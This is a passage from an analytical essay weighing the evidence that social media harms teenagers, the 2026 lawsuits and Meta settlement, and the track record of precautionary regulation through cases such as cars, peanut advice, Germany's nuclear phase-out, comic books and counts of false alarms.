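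Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five hours a day or more on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Haidt and Rausch add studies that followed the same children over time, and in several of these, heavy use came before worsening symptoms. They also cite natural experiments, in which researchers use an outside event as a substitute for random assignment. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and symptoms of mental illness rose on campuses soon after it arrived. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that young people's mental health worsened where fast internet became available. The Facebook study is stronger evidence about social media, because fast internet brings much else besides.

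### The sceptics

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024). She wrote that the book's claim of an epidemic of mental illness caused by digital technology "is not supported by science". Most of the data are correlations, and where researchers find a link over time, she argued, it is because young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. She feared that blaming social media would distract people from the real causes, though she still wants considerable reforms to the platforms. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not show that influence runs only from poor mental health to social media use, and that recent research mostly finds that heavy use comes first, sometimes with influence in both directions.

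Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski raised a statistical objection in 2019, using survey answers from more than 350,000 British and American teenagers. Researchers can analyse such data in many defensible ways, depending on which questions they count as measuring wellbeing and which differences between children they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of analyses instead of choosing one. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as strong a negative link with wellbeing, and wearing glasses had a stronger one. Orben and Przybylski thought the effect of technology was too small to justify a change in policy.

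In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, which advise the government, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee did not declare the platforms safe, and it called for standards on their design. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later cited the review to the Senate to defend the company.

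The committee relied on an analysis in which Jeff Hancock of Stanford and his colleagues pooled 226 studies and found a correlation of just 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch object that "overall wellbeing" combines too many things. The same analysis found much higher correlations for depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18).

Official reviews also differ because they draw on different sources. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three high-profile reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1 percent of their sources overlapped.

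### How large is a small effect?

The two camps often describe the same number in different ways. A correlation of 0.13 means that social media use explains 0.13 squared, or 1.7 percent, of the variation in depressive symptoms, which sounds negligible. But if use and symptoms both follow bell curves, and the tenth of teenagers with the worst symptoms are counted as depressed, then about 14 percent of the heaviest tenth of users would be depressed, against about 6 percent of the lightest tenth. Haidt can therefore truthfully say that the heaviest users run about twice the risk of the lightest, even though, as a sceptic could point out, knowing how much a teenager uses social media barely helps to predict their mood.

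Neither description shows what causes what. Cornfield's argument that no hidden trait could explain the risk from smoking is much weaker for social media. A trait might need to be only two or three times as common among heavy users to explain a doubled risk of depression, and loneliness or trouble at home could easily be that much more common.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign some people to cut down on social media, so hidden traits even out between the groups. Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 such trials with 5,544 participants. The psychologist Chris Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 and found a smaller effect. The last column of the table shows where an average person, who starts in 50th place out of 100, would end up after cutting down.

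| Pooled result | Benefit (standard deviations) | New place out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell: anxiety | 0.28 | 61 |
| Burnell: wellbeing | 0.22 | 59 |
| Burnell: depression | 0.19 | 58 |
| Ferguson: all outcomes | 0.088 | 54 |
| Ferguson's data, under a week | −0.175 | 43 |
| Ferguson's data, over a week | 0.156 | 56 |

Ferguson's 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.018 to 0.197, which is compatible with no effect, and he concluded that the experiments undermine the causal claim. Haidt and Rausch reply that he combined trials of a day or two, in which people may feel something like withdrawal, with longer trials that helped.

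Splitting results by length after seeing them can produce patterns by chance, but this pattern makes sense and agrees with the larger set of trials. The bigger weakness is that these trials can't use a placebo. People who give up Instagram know it, and many have read that it will make them happier. The trials also last only weeks, and many use college students instead of 13-year-olds. Haidt and Rausch think this understates the harm, because puberty may be a sensitive period and because anyone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. They may be right, but their argument is a reason to run trials with whole groups of younger teenagers, not evidence of a larger effect.

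A small average gain in wellbeing can meaningfully reduce the number of people with very low scores. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which scores below 41 suggest depression. About 7.7 percent of people score that low. If everyone gained 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, the share would fall by a third, to 5 percent. With Ferguson's smaller estimate of the gain, it would fall by about a sixth, to 6.5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the unhappiest people gain as much as everyone else and that the gain lasts.

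Other influences look larger than social media. In the UK and Ireland, according to a summary of the World Happiness Report (2026), the gap in life satisfaction between girls who feel they belong at school and girls who do not is four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) raise a further difficulty for the historical claim in their *Executive summary* of the same report. Social media is just as common outside the West, yet young people's happiness there has not fallen relative to adults'.

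The sceptics therefore have the stronger case about the 2010s, at least for now, but Haidt has the stronger case on whether cutting down on social media helps, since most of the trials suggest a modest benefit. Many accounts of the dispute treat these two questions as one, which makes the disagreement look wider than it is.

### How much proof to ask for

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil jury, which only has to find a claim more likely true than not. They argue that if social media is safe, an age limit would only make children wait until 16 to open an account, but if it is harmful, doing nothing would leave millions of them with worse mental health.

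In the notation of the earlier worked example, they claim that B is small and H is large. If they are right, a civil jury's standard is too strict, because a p far below one half would justify acting. Their case therefore depends less on winning the scientific argument than on the claim that a false alarm would do little harm. That claim needs more support than they give it. In a survey they cite, 74 percent of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52 percent said it made them feel accepted or supported in hard times.

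They do have one strong piece of evidence that B is low. In a 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked to assume that most others on campus would quit too, they gave an average price below zero, meaning they would pay to have everyone stop. This is the same collective action problem as with phones in schools, and a rule that covers everyone can solve it.

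### Company research and Australia's age limit

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of internal documents. In the most quoted of these studies, one in three teenage girls said that Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 percent said it helped. Because the study relied on the girls' own opinions, it was weak evidence about whether Instagram was the cause, but good evidence that the company had heard of the problem.

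Court filings in November 2025 revealed an experiment that gives more direct evidence about cause. In 2020 Meta and the research firm Nielsen ran Project Mercury, in which randomly chosen users left Facebook for a week. Those users reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by media coverage of the company. The objection is reasonable, since people who have read bad things about Facebook may expect to feel better without it, but Meta could have designed a better experiment if it believed this.

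Australia acted next, requiring platforms from 10 December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The government was concerned about children's mental and physical health and did not wait for researchers to agree. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), published the first results in July. It surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the rule began and again about three months later.

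| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having it | 43.3% | 36.3% |

After Australia banned social media for under-16s, about a fifth of those with accounts no longer had them, but most children used social media as often as before. Most account holders kept their accounts or opened new ones, mainly because platforms' age checks failed. Some parents also knew less than before about what their children did online, especially parents of girls and of 10-to-12-year-olds. Holt (2026) notes in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children did not turn to AI chatbots in significantly greater numbers.

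The survey has no comparison group, because the rule covers every Australian child. Children also tend to open accounts as they get older, so the true effect may be a little larger than the table suggests. eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the rule improves wellbeing. It is following more than 4,000 children and families over two years. The drop in children who feel left out is the most promising early result, because the collective action argument predicts it, but the benefit will stay small while four in five children remain on the platforms.

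### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. It was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers challenged the apps' design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters. They showed the jury a Meta document advising that to win teenagers the company "must bring them in as tweens".

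Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the apps had created them. The verdict rests on one person's history and on company documents, so it does not settle how social media affects teenagers on average.

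The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July. A second trial in Los Angeles never began. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled, and the teenage plaintiff then dropped the case against Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case depended even less on psychology. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and failed to protect young users from sexual predators. A judge later added $567 million to repair the harm.

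### The settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $18 billion. The trial combined claims that Meta had designed its apps for compulsive use, deceived the public about their safety and illegally collected data from children under 13. The data claim did not require any proof about mental health. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the case settled before the jury reached a verdict.

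The headline figure of $18 billion overstates what Meta must pay. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), the firm sum is $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms and payments. Texas gets up to $1 billion separately. The firm sum averages about $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta had calculated that losing the trial could cost as much as $1.4 trillion in penalties, so it had a strong reason to settle whatever the science showed.

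The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the limit will drop to one hour and the block will run from 10pm to 7am. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and pay for an independent auditor. The judge approved the deal the same day. It covers 48 states, all except New Mexico, which had already won its own case, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

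The states sued Meta in 2023 and settled about three years later. They took about four and a half years to settle with the tobacco companies, which they first sued in 1994, more than four decades after the first strong evidence against smoking. People who favour permissionless innovation can fairly count the Meta settlement as a success for correcting products after the fact, although it came fourteen years after Meta bought Instagram.

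### Is social media the new tobacco?

In 2026 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she would rather her children smoked than were left alone on social media. She later explained that she had wanted to draw attention to the risks online, not to play down smoking. In May the UK's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges compared doctors' growing concern about online harm with their predecessors' concern as the effects of smoking emerged. The British politician Wes Streeting compared technology companies' tactics with those of cigarette makers.

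In *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (June 2026), the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) objects to ranking the harms of smoking and social media. It says that smoking kills nearly two-thirds of long-term smokers and that "harm is not a competition". ASH thinks the industries' conduct can be compared, since both have lobbied hard against rules that threaten their profits, and cigarette companies never solved the problem voluntarily.

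Frederiksen's comparison of social media with smoking greatly overstates the harm of social media. Men who smoked were about 14 times as likely to get lung cancer, while the heaviest users of social media have about twice the risk of depression, and social media may cause only part of that increase. Depression also responds to changes in use within weeks, whereas lung cancer takes decades to appear, so if the average effect of social media were close to that of cigarettes, hundreds of studies should have made it obvious by now.

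The comparison between Meta's conduct and that of the tobacco companies has better support. When Meta stopped work on Project Mercury, one employee reportedly warned that the company would look like the tobacco firms, which had known "cigs were bad" and kept it to themselves. The documents that became public may not be typical, because lawyers selected them. However, cigarette makers spread doubt about a question that scientists had largely settled, while Meta withheld evidence on a question that is still open. Academics such as Odgers and Orben raised most of the doubts about social media in published research, so it would be unfair to call those doubts manufactured.

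In 2024, after Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for warning labels on social media, the historian Stephen Mihm argued against them in the Butler Eagle article *Social media labels would be worse than cigarette labels*. He argued that any label would be vague because scientists have reached no consensus like the one on smoking, and that a vague label would protect the companies as the 1965 cigarette law did. The 2026 trials support part of his argument. The states accused Meta of hiding the risks, and an official warning on every screen would have let the company answer that users already knew about them.

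### Social media's five dates

| | Date | Missing or disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence | Between 2019 and 2023 | Disputed: many researchers still think the evidence weak |
| Expert agreement | None | Missing |
| First official warning | 2023: US Surgeon General | The National Academies took a more cautious view the same year |
| First binding rule | December 2025: Australia's age limit | In the US, the 2026 settlement binds only Meta |
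| First measured fall in harm | None | Missing: Australia's results on wellbeing are still to come |

The first row uses Haidt's own account. Haidt (2023) wrote that scepticism had been justified in 2019 but no longer was. On those dates the delay was between two and six years, much shorter than the 15 years for tobacco and for alcohol in pregnancy.

Measuring the delay from the first strong evidence leaves out the years before anyone had gathered it. Haidt and Rausch date the arrival of social media on teenagers' phones to about 2012. A child who was 11 then was 24 when Australia's rule took effect, and for most of that time researchers had little more than correlations.

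## Cars, peanuts, nuclear power and comic books as cases against precaution

People who doubt the delayed-learning argument often cite four cases, each of which counts against caution for a different reason. Cars did enormous damage, but societies kept them and made them safer. Doctors told parents to keep peanuts from babies, which probably caused some of those babies to develop an allergy. Germany closed its nuclear plants and burned more coal. American parents and politicians turned against comic books after a psychiatrist presented altered evidence.

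### Cars: a harmful technology that people kept

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited horseless vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines that frightened horses and broke up roads, since the petrol car was still 20 years away. It dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead until 1896, ten years after Karl Benz patented his car in Germany. It's hard to say how much this held back British car makers, but by then their German and French rivals were well ahead. The rule may have made sense for the steam engines of 1865, but it was a mistake to keep it for petrol cars.

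After 1896 Britain was too lax about cars. Drivers needed a licence from 1903 but did not have to pass a test until 1935. No More Marking recounts that the novelist Agatha Christie could barely drive when she took her husband to work during the General Strike of 1926. In 1934, when Britain had about 2.4 million vehicles, road crashes killed 7,343 people. In 2023, with about 41 million vehicles, crashes killed 1,624.

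The United States has the longest record of deaths by distance driven. These are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's figures.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 |
| 1946 | 31,874 | 9.4 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 40,901 | 1.3 |

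At the 1966 rate, the driving Americans did in 2023 would have killed nearly 180,000 people.

Supporters of a progress-based framing can point to the top of the table, where the death rate fell by 80 percent between 1921 and 1961, before any federal safety standard for cars existed. But much of that drop came from driving licences, traffic lights, police and better roads, which governments provided. The rate then rose by 12 percent between 1961 and 1966.

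In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. Congress then passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 without a vote against it. The act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, which had to have seat belts from 1968. By 1980 the road death rate had fallen by about 40 percent.

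The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved nobody, because drivers who felt safer drove faster and killed more pedestrians. Later researchers mostly found that drivers do this a little, but not enough to cancel the benefit. In 2015 the safety administration estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Carmakers would have fitted some of this equipment anyway, so the standards did not save all of those lives.

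The gains also came late. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other makers copy it, but no American state required people to wear one until New York did in 1984. In 1983, about 14 percent of drivers wore one. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the 1966 act, he said that more than 1.5 million Americans had already died on the roads. Crashes hurt people immediately, so nobody had to wait decades for evidence of harm, as with lung cancer.

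The history of cars is therefore a better argument against bans than against rules. An official in 1900 who foresaw the deaths and applied the strong precautionary principle would have had to ban cars, and few people today would approve. But the risk per mile fell as far as it did because governments kept intervening, and an earlier safety act would have saved more lives.

### Peanuts: advice that caused the harm

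In 1998 a British government committee advised families with a history of allergies to keep peanuts from their children until the age of three. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for infants at high risk. No trial had shown that avoiding peanuts early in life prevented the allergy, but the advice seemed sensible because a child who never eats peanuts cannot have a reaction to eating them.

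Gideon Lack, an allergist in London, noticed that peanut allergy was rare in Israel. In 2008 he and his colleagues reported that 1.85 percent of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain had it, compared with 0.17 percent in Israel. The two groups shared much of their ancestry, but Israeli parents gave their babies a puffed peanut snack called Bamba, while British parents gave theirs almost no peanut.

Lack's team then ran a randomised trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy) and published the results in 2015. They recruited 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, leaving out those whose skin already reacted strongly to peanut. Half the families fed their child at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, spread over three or more meals, and the other half avoided peanuts. The researchers tested the children for peanut allergy at age five.

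| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, ate peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All children | 17.2% | 3.2% |

For every seven high-risk infants who ate peanut instead of avoiding it, one fewer became allergic. The protection lasted when the children stopped eating peanut for a year, and a 2024 follow-up still found a large difference in allergy rates when they were about 13.

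The American academy had withdrawn its advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2017 a panel convened by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases reversed it, telling parents of infants at highest risk to introduce peanut at four to six months, after a medical check. In October 2025 researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that, among children under three in a network of American practices, the share with a diagnosed peanut allergy fell from 0.79 percent before the new advice to 0.45 percent after 2017, a drop of 43 percent. The medical records did not show what the children had eaten, so something else may have contributed. Australia changed its advice in 2016, and a study there found a smaller fall, from 3.1 to 2.6 percent, which could be due to chance.

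The old advice, issued in 2000, cannot explain the whole rise in peanut allergy, because surveys showed the rate among American children doubling between 1997 and 2002, mostly too early for the advice to have had much effect. But the trial leaves little doubt that the advice raised the risk of peanut allergy for high-risk infants who followed it.

In the worked example, a false alarm deprived people of a benefit, B. Here the precaution caused the harm it was meant to prevent. The American advice stood for seventeen years before it was reversed, two years longer than the delay for tobacco. Doctors found the mistake only because Israeli parents had not followed the same advice, which gave Lack a comparison group. If every country had adopted it, the error might have lasted much longer.

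### Nuclear power: trading one risk for another

Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before 2011. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had planned to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest ones. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested, and within months Merkel restored the 2022 deadline and permanently closed eight of the seventeen reactors. The last three shut in April 2023.

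Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017, by which time ten reactors had shut. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records of electricity production, demand, weather and fuel prices, and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, compares a year with the closures to the same year without them.

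| Terawatt-hours a year | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Net imports are negative because Germany sold more power abroad than it bought. Coal replaced about two-thirds of the lost nuclear power. Pollution from power plants killed about 8,550 people a year with the phase-out and would have killed 7,407 without it, a difference of more than 1,100.

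Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) breaks down the phase-out's cost of $12 billion a year. Deaths, valued at $7.9 million each, account for $8.7 billion. Extra carbon dioxide, 36 million tons at $50 a ton, adds $1.8 billion, and more expensive electricity adds $1.6 billion. Current estimates put the benefits, a lower risk of an accident and less waste, at about $3 per megawatt-hour of nuclear power, or less than $200 million a year.

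The final version, which Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published in 2022 under the same title, gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion. At the low end of the range, the closures would break even if they prevented one accident of that size about every 60 years, which for ten reactors is one in 600 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world had seen two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in more than 14,000 reactor-years. An accident in a country as crowded as Germany might cost more than Fukushima did, but at that rate it would have to cost about twelve times as much for the closures to break even.

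The weakest point in the estimate is the last row of the table, which assumes that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Supporters of the phase-out think the closures sped up renewables. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, tested this using a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power that closely matched German emissions before 2011. More than half of it was Czechia and almost a third was the Netherlands. After 2011 Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than its synthetic counterpart, but the gap began to shrink in 2017 and had closed by 2023, as German renewables grew faster.

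This weakens the claim that the damage was permanent, but the extra emissions of the earlier years stayed in the air, and the deaths from pollution cannot be undone. The study also measures carbon dioxide, which does not track deaths exactly. Loiacono and colleagues say that Germany could have reduced the early harm by having clean replacements ready before closing the plants. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, adds that coal and imports filled most of the gap through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

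*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn*, a defence of German policy, argues that guaranteed prices for renewable power helped bring down the cost of solar panels. Jarvis and colleagues do not count this benefit, which people everywhere shared. But Germany introduced the guaranteed prices years before Fukushima and could have kept them without closing its reactors. The article also compares the publicity methods of the nuclear and fossil fuel industries to those of the tobacco companies. Even if the comparison is fair, it does not rebut the hourly records of how much coal Germany burned.

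The number of deaths is also uncertain, because it depends on how deadly researchers think a given amount of pollution is. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000. Spread over the years since the first closures, these come to roughly 500 and 1,600 deaths a year. Even the lowest figure is hard to justify by the accident risk. Still, 81 percent of Germans in a 2015 survey supported the phase-out. Toulouse School of Economics thinks this is because deaths from air pollution are scattered, while a meltdown happens in one place on live television.

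### Comic books: a campaign built on altered evidence

In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. He drew on the cases of troubled children he treated at a clinic in Harlem. Many of these children read comics, but so did nearly all American children then, and the book had no comparison group. Wertham testified to a Senate subcommittee that spring. That autumn publishers set up the Comics Code to head off legislation, and it restricted horror, crime and sex. Several publishers went out of business. Britain passed a law against horror comics in 1955.

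Wertham's papers became available to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, a library science professor at the University of Illinois, compared them with the book and reported in 2012 that he had altered, exaggerated and in places invented his evidence. To show that Batman comics appealed to homosexual fantasies, he had merged two young men into one patient and left out that they preferred Tarzan. In another case, he blamed comics for a girl's truancy without mentioning that she belonged to a gang and had trouble reading.

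Wertham manufactured certainty about a doubtful harm, whereas the tobacco companies had cast doubt on a real one. The effects of his error outlived him, as the last major publishers did not abandon the Comics Code until 2011, 57 years after the industry wrote it.

Comic books are the standard example of a technology panic, which is widespread alarm about a new medium or device that later evidence does not support. Magid (2024) collects others in *They Built What?!*, including fears that the telephone would cause deafness and that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad. In 1941 a study in the *Journal of Pediatrics* concluded that more than half of the children it examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema.

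Amy Orben, the psychologist who with Andrew Przybylski compared screens with potatoes, has tried to explain why such alarms keep coming back. She calls the pattern the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics, after the figure in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever. It has four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and society becomes worried about it, especially about its effects on children.
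2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them support, and leave it to scientists to find the answer.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory of how new media affect people. They ask the questions that others asked about the last technology.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy. By then a newer technology has arrived, and the cycle restarts.

Orben's account fits the dispute over social media well, but it does not show that the worries are wrong. The same cycle would occur with a harmful technology, because the research would still arrive too late. Her third stage amounts to a complaint about science, and the remedy she implies, faster research with better theory, would help detect real harms as well as calm false fears.

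Magid also gives an example that supports precaution. Before 2000, experts warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Almost nothing went wrong, but engineers had by then repaired most of the systems at risk. A warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. Magid admits that his own 1994 guide to children's online safety dwelt on dangers that turned out to be rare and left out a real one, cyberbullying.

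### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two large collections of case histories under the title *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and in every case action came too late. The editors had asked industry for examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but said they received none that were suitable. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the summary of the second collection, acknowledges this gap, which one chapter of the collection was written to fill.

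Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find every case that someone had called a false alarm in health or the environment. They found 88, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. To count a case as genuine, they required that regulators had acted against a suspected risk, and that later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist. Counting the categories in their full list gives these totals:

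| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

They concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

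Two of the four genuine cases did not involve restricting a technology. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at an army base. About 40 million people had the vaccine before reports of a rare paralysing illness ended the programme, and the epidemic never came. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn against a crop disease that then did little damage. The other two cases were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which had caused cancer in rats through a process that does not seem to matter in people, and the US government's refusal for years to approve more uses of radiation to kill germs in food.

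Hansen and Tickner rightly point out that a false alarm need not be a mistake. Officials in 1976 knew that a new flu strain had always led to a major epidemic before. Critics who list false alarms often treat every one as proof of bad judgement.

The claim that regulators can quickly catch over-regulation is less convincing. Congress did not repeal the saccharin warning label until 2000, 23 years after it was introduced. New approvals for food irradiation took well over a decade.

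The total of four also depends heavily on the definition. Neither nuclear power nor cars can count as a false alarm under it, because both carry real risks and the definition doesn't take into account whether the benefits are worth them. That is why nuclear power is in the "too narrow" row. Hansen and Tickner argue that American utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because of cost. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors. This is a strong reply about the United States, which had no formal ban, but it does not apply to Germany, where the government ordered working plants to close.

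The peanut advice and the Comics Code would not qualify either, because the first was advice rather than regulation and the industry imposed the second on itself. None of the four cases in this section would have added to the count.

In an article on the Cambridge Network website, a group called the Scientific Alliance similarly complained that the agency treated genetically modified crops and mobile phones as undecided when there was little evidence of harm. It also wrongly accused the agency of listing the measles vaccine as undecided. Hansen and Tickner classed the vaccine as an alarm that no regulator acted on, and they accepted that large studies had found no link with autism.

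The complaint about undecided cases is stronger. Scientists can hardly ever prove that a product is harmless, so a strict standard of proof keeps many false alarms in the undecided row indefinitely. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in people. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless and regulated, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5 to 41 percent of the list. The evidence on some has already moved in that direction. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

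### Cases chosen by their outcomes

Even a perfect sorting of the 88 cases would not show how often precaution is mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had already called false alarms. They can say how many of those cases really were false alarms. Many were not, including global warming, PCBs and damage to the ozone layer. They would need the total number of precautionary rules to say how often regulators raise false alarms, and a comparable count of misses to say that misses are more common. The *Late lessons* volumes never made such a count.

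The European Environment Agency's own cases have the opposite bias. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of its 2001 volume, lists the questions that the editors asked every author, starting with when "the first credible scientific early warning" had appeared. An author who knows that asbestos kills people can search the archives and will nearly always find someone who said so early. People rarely search for early warnings about things that turned out to be harmless, except when writing about panics.

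Suppose 1,000 new technologies appear, and 50 are seriously harmful. Scientists give an early warning about 45 of the 50, but also about 190 of the 950 harmless ones.

| | Early warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless or worth its harms | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

A regulator who hears a warning today needs to know how often such warnings are right. In the table, 45 of the 235 warnings were right, or 19 percent. A historian who studies only the harmful technologies correctly finds an early warning in nine cases out of ten and concludes that governments should have listened. A historian of panics correctly finds 190 warnings that came to nothing. Neither could work out the 19 percent, because each has only one row of the table.

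If warnings were right 19 percent of the time, close to the p of 0.2 in the worked example, a rule that imposed little burden would be worth adopting but a burdensome ban might not be. If they were right 80 percent of the time, much stronger rules would make sense. The lists of famous cases are compatible with either figure.

In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) draws on the *Late lessons* volumes to argue that companies have often lied to sell their products and that there is no reason to assume the AI industry is different. The cases show that companies with a harmful product and a lot of money to lose have repeatedly misled people. That is a good reason to check what AI companies say. It is much weaker evidence that their products are as harmful as asbestos, because the volumes contain almost no products that turned out to be safe, and the makers of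 safe products may have exaggerated and lobbied just as hard.

False alarms are also harder to find than missed dangers. Doctors could count the deaths from asbestos, but when a regulator keeps a useful product off the market, there are no cases to examine. Researchers found the mistake in the peanut advice because one country had not followed it, and they could estimate the harm from closing German reactors only because other plants kept running and kept records. If a restriction applies everywhere and without exception, people may never find out that it was a mistake, so any list of known false alarms is probably too short.

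To make a fair count, a researcher could take every product that scientists or officials publicly questioned in, say, 1985, before anyone knew which warnings were right, and find out what had happened to each one forty years later. Neither the agency nor its critics has done this.

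## AI chatbots and children, at home and at school

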